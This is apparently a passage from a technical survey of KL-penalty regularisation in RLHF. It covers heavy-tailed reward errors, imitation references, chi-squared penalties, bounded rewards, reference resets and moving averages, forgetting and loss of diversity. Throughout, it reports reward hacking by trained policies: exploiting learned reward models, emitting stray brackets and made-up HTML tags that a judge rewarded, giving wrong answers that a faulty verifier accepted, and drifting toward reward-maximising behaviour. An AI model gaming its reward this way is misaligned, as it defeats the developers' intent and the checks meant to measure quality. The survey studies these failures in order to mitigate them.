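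The largest gain that the data can support grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, it is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the KL budget by only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gain about as well as $\ln M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 and 0.990) and much better than $\sqrt M$ (0.803). Slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Their theory also predicts a plateau instead of a decline, because their proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, so its average equals the true average under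 any policy. Real reward models, however, overestimate the reward of the responses that optimisation favours.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a small KL divergence from the reference model can allow an unlimited gain in learned reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

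Suppose the reference model's responses have a heavy-tailed learned reward. The construction takes three steps:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$.
2. Raise the probability of responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down all other responses equally, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

If a policy gives total probability $c/t$ to responses with reward above a threshold $t$, those responses contribute at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the average reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the total probability of those responses under the reference model. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, $\ln(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

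The table uses $c = 10$ and compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ (for $x$ above 1), with an exponential tail, where that chance is $e^{-x}$.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Divergence with the heavy tail | Divergence with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 9.99 nats |

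With the heavy tail, the average reward rises from 1.5 to more than 16 in every row, while the KL divergence from the reference policy falls towards zero. If $c$ grows slowly with the threshold, the average reward grows without bound and the divergence still falls towards zero. With the exponential tail, raising the average from 1 to 11 takes a divergence of nearly 10 nats, and no policy with that average has a divergence below 7.6 nats.

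In the heavy-tailed case, true quality $V$ hardly changes. If $V$ has a light tail, its average must return to the reference model's level as the divergence vanishes. A larger β does not help, because the reference model's average of $e^{U/\beta}$, $Z$, is infinite at every β and no optimal policy exists. However, the proof shows only that policies with high reward and little divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more probably increase both the reward and the divergence.

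The result is different if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Suppose quality V and error X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, which raises average quality and average error by 1/β each. At β = 0.5, quality rises by 2 with a KL divergence of 4 nats, and half the gain in learned reward comes from better quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper bound, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. In this case the penalty is harmless but unnecessary, since weakening it always improves the responses.

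The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's error and the response's quality are not independent. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A response can exceed a learned reward of 10 only if its quality is above 10 (about one chance in $10^{23}$) or its error is above 9 (a few chances in a million), so almost all such responses are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that their average quality approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the better responses between −1 and 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold, but quality stops improving with either value.

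They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that these models are not heavy-tailed where it matters, although a stronger search might find worse cases.

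### References that imitate under uncertainty

Keeping a policy close to a reference model is reassuring only if the reference model is trustworthy. A language model is usually trained to imitate human writers, and the people who rely on it trust those writers more than the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation while differing greatly from the human writers.

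Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the model.

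Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The proof runs as follows:

1. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour.
2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, enough to specify the reward, the event and a few details. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's.
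3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
4. After the event, a reward-maximising policy matches a part of the imitation with at least that weight, so its divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ is 30 bits, the total KL divergence is at most 21 nats, however long the policy then runs. More demonstrations help only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem matters most if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues expect for very capable agents.

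Their experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as both the reference model and a simulated student. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. With an ordinary per-token KL penalty, the researchers could not find a workable β. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never learned anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

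With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the reference model predicted further silence. Longer conversations did not reduce this behaviour, although the budget per token was smaller. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the trained teacher to the untrained model in only 11% of comparisons at 20 nats and 15% at 10 nats.

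The experiment supports the idea that once a policy has incurred the KL penalty for switching the reference model into a simple pattern, it can continue the pattern with almost no further penalty. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are usually simple, and Mixtral is only loosely comparable to an ideal Bayesian imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how people act. If three such hypotheses give an action 30%, 25% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%. The probability left after summing over all actions is the chance that the agent asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL divergence from the people is no larger than its divergence from this reference. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation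 for large models, and the method could also prevent useful behaviour that people would never show.

### The chi-squared alternative

Another approach keeps the reference model and changes the measure of distance. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

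It measures directly how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}.$$

The quantity under the first root equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. Suppose the reward model is wrong about a single response with a reference probability of one in a million, and the policy raises that probability to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50. The average error under the policy is then 10 times the root-mean-square error under the reference model, almost the maximum the inequality allows.

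The chi-squared divergence also penalises the heavy-tailed construction. It is about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 in the three rows of the earlier table, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. This protection fails if the reward's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose χPO, a variant of DPO that combines the KL and χ² divergences. It replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio $z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \ln z$ and limits extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can make a response at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as probable as it is under the reference model, up to a constant factor. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R/\beta = 10$, these two expressions are 11 and about 22,000.

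They prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi^*} = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $N$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $V$ limits the range of the implicit rewards. The important term is $C^{\pi^*}$, because it means the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, whereas the known guarantees for DPO require them to cover every policy that training might choose. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the policy class contains the regularised optimum. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 at $R = 5$, so the bound is very loose for large rewards.

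In a small example from the paper, the reference model gives four answers probabilities of 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%, and their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Neither 5% answer appears in the data, and the learned reward swaps their values. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum gives the wrongly favoured answer a probability of 94%, and the average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. With the combined penalty, which uses both divergences, that answer gets 26% and the true reward rises to 0.36. This comparison favours the combined penalty because it is stronger at the same β. With the KL penalty alone at β = 0.5, the true reward would be about 0.33. The paper proves that the gap becomes much harder to close by tuning β as the rare answers become rarer.

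Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods' best results are nearly the same, so χPO mainly helps by limiting the damage from a poor choice of β or training length. Both methods learned from a fixed dataset, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

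Later theory suggests that the KL penalty is weak mainly when it is the only protection against exploitation of the reward model. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that learning with a KL penalty can be efficient even when the data cover only a single good policy, provided the reward estimates are deliberately pessimistic where data are scarce. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, the corresponding guarantees either require much broader coverage or include an exponential factor.

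In simulated control, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This penalty led to higher true reward than penalising action probabilities in every environment tested, and the choice of coefficient mattered less than with KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the coefficient in the guarantee as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the learned reward's standard deviation and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. When $r$ is 0.8, the coefficient is 0.6 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 2.4 if $\sigma$ is 4. A developer who rescales the reward must therefore rescale the penalty too. Setting the coefficient also requires an estimate of $r$, although nobody can observe the true reward directly.

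### Bounded rewards

Shifting and rescaling a reward cannot remove a heavy tail. The chance that $(U-\mu)/\sigma$ exceeds $x$ is the chance that $U$ exceeds $\mu + \sigma x$, so only the tail's units change. Under a KL penalty, dividing the reward by σ is equivalent to replacing β with βσ, which does not help because $Z$ is infinite for every positive β. Group normalisation is an exception because, however extreme the reward, it limits every advantage, to 2.65 in a group of eight.

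A bounded transformation of the reward removes the tail. If all rewards lie within a range of 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model can gain at most 0.1. Clipping, a familiar way to stabilise training, bounds the reward if the limits are fixed, and so does the sigmoid, or logistic function. The log-sigmoid, which Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed for RLHF in 2024, has no lower limit, but its upper limit of zero is enough to stop a policy from exploiting extremely high rewards. It also turns a Bradley-Terry reward into the log probability that a response beats a chosen standard, which is the kind of reward that the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty requires.

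Fu and colleagues apply a sigmoid to the difference between a response's reward and that of a response from the reference model, which gives the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response. With their KL coefficient of β = 0.005, raising the difference from 5 to 10 offsets 1,000 nats of divergence if the raw reward is used, but only 1.3 nats after the sigmoid. Raising it from 0 to 5 still offsets 99 nats after the sigmoid. The transformation therefore strengthens the effective penalty as the reward rises.

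The table compares the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model before and after PPO training. It gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Reward used for training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one deviation from the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
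| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Running minimum and maximum, scaled to 0–1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Running normalisation did not prevent the collapse, which is consistent with the argument about tails, although the experiment does not show that the errors were heavy-tailed. Clipping also failed, which is more surprising, but its limits followed the running mean and so could keep rising with the policy's rewards. Clipping also left the rewards in their raw unit, whereas the two most successful transformations bounded them between 0 and 1, which made the same β more restrictive. Since raising β also helped in these experiments, part of the benefit of bounding may come from a stronger effective penalty. Averaging the weights of five reward models, without bounding the reward, raised the win rate to 60.7%.

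The sigmoid also prevented collapses in a larger Gemma2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with the raw reward, and the sigmoid helped it little. The sigmoid had a smaller effect with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no value network for large rewards to destabilise, though its limit on advantages could be another reason. The sigmoid improved the best checkpoint little, so its main practical benefit was a longer period in which a developer could stop training safely.

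Bounding the reward discards information about the best and worst outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. The bound must also apply to each response's reward, because bounding only the average still lets the policy exploit heavy tails to reach a high average with almost no divergence, and makes doing so more attractive.

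Bounding the reward also does not correct errors within the permitted range. The checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* could only accept or reject an answer, which bounded the reward, but the policy still learned to give wrong answers almost every time.

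## Fixed, moving and absent reference models

Most of the theory so far assumes that the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. A developer can also move the reference during training, or do without one.

| Reference | How it changes | What limits total drift from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never | The effective penalty |
| Periodic resets | Becomes a copy of the current policy at intervals | The effective penalty and the number of resets |
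| Moving average | Follows the policy's weights with a lag | Only the speed and length of training |
| None | Does not apply | Only the speed and length of training |

### What resets do to the ideal policy

Suppose training reaches the ideal policy for a frozen reference, and the developer then makes that policy the new reference and trains again with the same reward and β. As with the step limits described earlier, each round multiplies every answer's probability by another $e^{r/\beta}$. After $n$ completed rounds, the policy is

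$$\pi_n(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)^n = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/n)},$$

which is the optimum of a single run at β/n. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 leave the policy 1.95 nats from the starting model, as one run at β = 0.5 does, but only 0.32 nats from its latest reference. A program that logs only the current penalty therefore understates the total drift.

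By this argument, resetting the reference model has the same effect as weakening the penalty if training reaches the optimum. Real training rarely does, and the path it takes affects where it stops. A single run at β/n has a weak penalty from the first step, whereas resetting keeps the penalty strong in every round and starts each round where the previous one ended.

### Resets, schedules and gradient regularisation

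Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and, like Gao and colleagues, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 8 billion parameters.

One run reset the reference model every 200 steps at β = 0.3, and another kept it frozen at β = 0.06. In theory, six rounds of resetting (1,200 steps) are equivalent to a frozen reference with β = 0.3/6 = 0.05, so the two runs should have produced nearly the same policy. Their learned rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No value of β with a frozen reference matched the resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal policy as resetting, worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting.

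The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the dataset's own.

| Model | DPO | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference in DPO changed these win rates by less than two points in either direction.

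Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the learned reward. They argue that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the reward a lot. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient spiked after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. The policy's sensitivity to small changes in its parameters and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses also shrank, so the next round started in a region where the reward model was more accurate. Because the gradient shrinks only after the reward stops improving, each round has to continue past that point, and longer rounds generally worked better.

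If flat regions are what help, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation drops the reference model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \gamma\,\big\lVert \nabla J \big\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected learned reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one setup this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

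A second experiment used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons and judged the results.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Frozen reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

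Here resets were no better than a frozen reference overall, so their large advantage in summarisation may not generalise. Gradient regularisation did best at every size. In three runs of the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline, it beat the frozen reference each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model. The win rate of a single method varied by more than 10 points between runs, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence on their own.

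The theory behind gradient regularisation also assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, whereas in practice changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reward model could be wrong over a broad, flat region, in which case the method would steer the policy towards that region.

### Resets in long training runs

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) instead used resets to recover when training stalled or got worse. At NVIDIA, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When they extended the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. At other points, progress stalled and the divergence from the reference spiked. They then did "hard resets", copying the current policy into the reference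 and clearing the optimiser's stored averages. Training improved again after these resets, over a sequence of eight runs.

They suggest that the penalty had come to dominate the loss. That is hard to reconcile with their β of 0.0001, at which 100 nats of divergence reduce the reward by only 0.01. With the k3 estimator they used in the loss, a token must be about 10,000 times less probable under the policy than under the reference before the penalty's gradient on it matches that from an advantage of 1. The penalty could therefore have dominated only through a few extreme tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also doubt the explanation. If it were right, a smaller β from the start should have worked as well as resets, but in their summarisation runs it did not.

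Clearing the optimiser may have mattered as much as moving the reference. The NVIDIA team also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit between runs, so the overall gains of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles cannot be credited to resets. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the correct format, since the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

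### A moving-average reference

A moving average replaces occasional jumps with continuous small ones. After each update, or every few updates, the program sets

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is slightly below 1. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, got their best results with η = 0.99 and an update every 10 steps. At that rate, the reference absorbs half of a sudden change in the policy after about 690 steps.

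They also analyse how the policy moves relative to such a reference. Take a single direction in parameter space, and let δ be the policy's lead over the reference, α the learning rate, $g$ the pull of the reward, and λ the sensitivity of the policy's outputs to movement in that direction. When the lead is small,

$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + \alpha g.$$

If $g$ stays constant, the lead settles at $\alpha g/(1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda)$. Substituting this into the policy's own update shows that it keeps moving, at a fraction

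$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of its unpenalised speed. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the fraction is one half. With a frozen reference η is 1, the fraction is zero, and the policy comes to rest. A moving average therefore slows drift, most of all in directions that strongly affect the outputs, but never stops it while the reward keeps pulling. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the penalty overcorrects by more each time and training becomes unstable.

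On six sets of mathematics problems, replacing the frozen reference with a moving average raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.3% to 52.8%. It also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. In a second experiment, where a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine, the same replacement raised the average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the divergence exactly for the 32 or so most probable tokens raised it further, to 42.3%. Most of the 35.6% relative gain over GRPO therefore came from the exact computation rather than the moving reference.

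Zhang and Ba still needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Their rewards came from checking answers, so the results do not show whether a moving average is safe with a learned reward. The Reddit experiments with resets are better evidence about learned rewards, and they are encouraging for resetting the reference at long intervals.

### Why many reasoning runs drop the penalty

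*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, removes the penalty. The paper argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so holding it there is unnecessary. DAPO also scores answers with a fixed rule, because a learned reward model can be exploited. The paper reports that adding its other changes one by one raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%, but these results do not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

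*UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, omits the penalty, as DAPO does. Ackermann and colleagues report that the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omit it, while Kimi K2 keeps a penalty for stability. DeepSeek's V3.2 report allows a weak penalty or none for mathematics. These reports mostly concern answers that a rule or program can check, and they don't establish a common practice for learned rewards.

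*Scaling Up RL* disputes the argument even for reasoning. It argues that dropping the penalty makes sense for a base model without supervised fine-tuning, whose way of reasoning is little worth preserving, but that a model that already reasons coherently benefits from a small penalty. In NVIDIA's ablation, the variety of the policy's outputs fell sharply early in training when there was no penalty, and a penalty with a β of 0.0001 reduced the fall. DAPO's looser upper limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability also reduced it, which may be one reason DAPO works without a reference model.

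The case for removing the reference model depends on the reward being correct. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on the same grade-school mathematics problems, using either a rule that checked the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged it as the reward. The table gives true accuracy.

| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
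| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Frozen reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, although the judge could see the correct answer. β was not tuned in these runs, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the smaller model's score less with the rule. Even so, the larger model needed a penalty only with the judge, and the source of the reward was the only difference. A reward model fitted to human comparisons resembles the judge more than the rule. On AlpacaFarm, too, removing the penalty lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 52.8% to 44.2%.

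### How far a policy drifts without a penalty

A policy trained without a reference model does not necessarily move far from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged those skills, most severely in mathematics.

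A model's divergence from its starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. In a small image-classification task, a quadratic curve in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%. For language models, the quadratic curve explained 71%.

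Training on the policy's own outputs kept the divergence low. A version that learned only from its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, whereas an offline method that learned from both good and bad examples behaved like supervised training. Supervised training could even cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used labels computed to be the correct ones closest to the starting model's own predictions.

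Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives 50% to a wrong answer, 30% to one right answer and 20% to another. The closest policy that is always right gives the two right answers 60% and 40%, at a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Supervised training on only the second right answer would push the divergence to ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A KL-penalised run approaches the same closest policy as β approaches zero, so in this idealised setting a tiny penalty and no penalty lead to essentially the same policy.

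This tendency does not protect against a bad reward, because the closest policy that scores well on a faulty reward is still a faulty policy. The evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers say they do not know why divergence on a new task damages old skills.

### Forgetting

In the InstructGPT sweep, even a very strong KL penalty, which acts only on the training prompts, did not fully restore the lost test scores. This is evidence against relying on a KL penalty to cure forgetting, even if forgetting correlates strongly with divergence. *CFA* (2026), on models that handle images and text, also finds that forgetting follows changes in a policy's outputs more than changes in its weights. Its method compares the policy with the frozen starting model on a fixed set of content-free inputs, and computes the starting model's outputs only once.

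A guarantee against forgetting requires very small changes to the policy. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the fall in expected reward on an earlier task using the divergence on that task's own prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is again the Pinsker limit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response diverges by 0.5 nats, and the bound then allows expected reward to fall by 0.5.

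Policies can also forget what they learned earlier in the same run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's progress on each problem into its best gain so far and the part it has since lost. If the success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 80% and back to 50%, the gain is 60 points and the loss is 30, while an ordinary score shows only a 30-point improvement. The paper traces the losses to how the policy selects its own training data. Once the policy solves a problem every time, that problem stops producing updates, and later updates for other problems can undo the policy's ability to solve it.

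To isolate this effect, they collected the successful responses from GRPO runs and trained fresh models to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B trained in the original order had an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points and solved 51.9% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 3.6 points and 59.4% when the responses were shuffled. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the losses in both these experiments and reinforcement learning.

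These results are compatible with *RL's Razor*, which averaged over unrelated benchmarks and compared reinforcement learning with a worse method. They also show a limit of the frozen reference, which cannot preserve a skill that the policy acquired during training because the starting model never had it. A reset or moving reference could, if it moves before the policy loses the skill.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), policies that moved further from the reference during safety training, within a set limit, kept more of their safety after fine-tuning for another purpose than policies that stayed closer.

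### Loss of diversity

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty keeps outputs varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be negligible, as it was for answer A in the three-answer example at β = 0.1.

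As described earlier, GX-Chen and colleagues go further. They argue that the objective itself can narrow the outputs, because its optimum keeps the reference model's imbalance between equally rewarded answers.

Training can narrow the outputs more than the optimum does. In the example of two right answers, at 30% and 20%, each policy-gradient step without a penalty raises the raw preference for a right answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one gains faster. With very small, exact steps and a separate preference for each answer, the policy reaches 99% success with 82% on the first right answer and 17% on the second, rather than keeping the original 3:2 ratio. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.76 nats, close to the minimum of 0.64 for that success rate. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting model, as *RL's Razor* predicts, and still lose much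 of its variety. The policy in this example also differs from the theorem's closest policy, because the theorem treats training as repeated filtering and refitting, which gradient steps only approximate.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so β needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage of common answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that the KL penalty does not stop a policy from settling on one kind of high-reward answer.

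The variety a reference model can preserve depends on how varied its own outputs are. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to compare a frozen-reference penalty, at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, with replaying correct solutions found during training. The table shows results for two of the tasks, with the penalty at β = 0.3. A higher diversity score means more varied solutions.

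| Task and method | Diversity | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The starting model's PantryPlan solutions were already varied, with a score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved this variety without reducing accuracy. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented most of the learning.

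The direction of the divergence also matters, but experiments conflict on which is better. The swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, penalises the policy for giving low probability to outputs that the reference model often produces. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, the swapped version kept outputs more varied and scored 42.3% against 36.4%, but the usual version matched it once they added a term that encouraged variety. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the usual version worked better on mathematics, probably because the swapped version kept more variety than was useful for the task.

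### Odd language

A reward that checks only the final answer leaves the rest of the text unconstrained. *DAPO* reports that overlong responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. It addressed this with token averaging and a penalty on excessive length. In the runs with a language-model judge, unregularised policies learned to add stray brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

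A weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. NVIDIA's third run had a reference model and a β of 0.0001, yet the policy began repeating its answers without ending the response. The team stopped the repetition by changing the reward to penalise responses that did not end properly.
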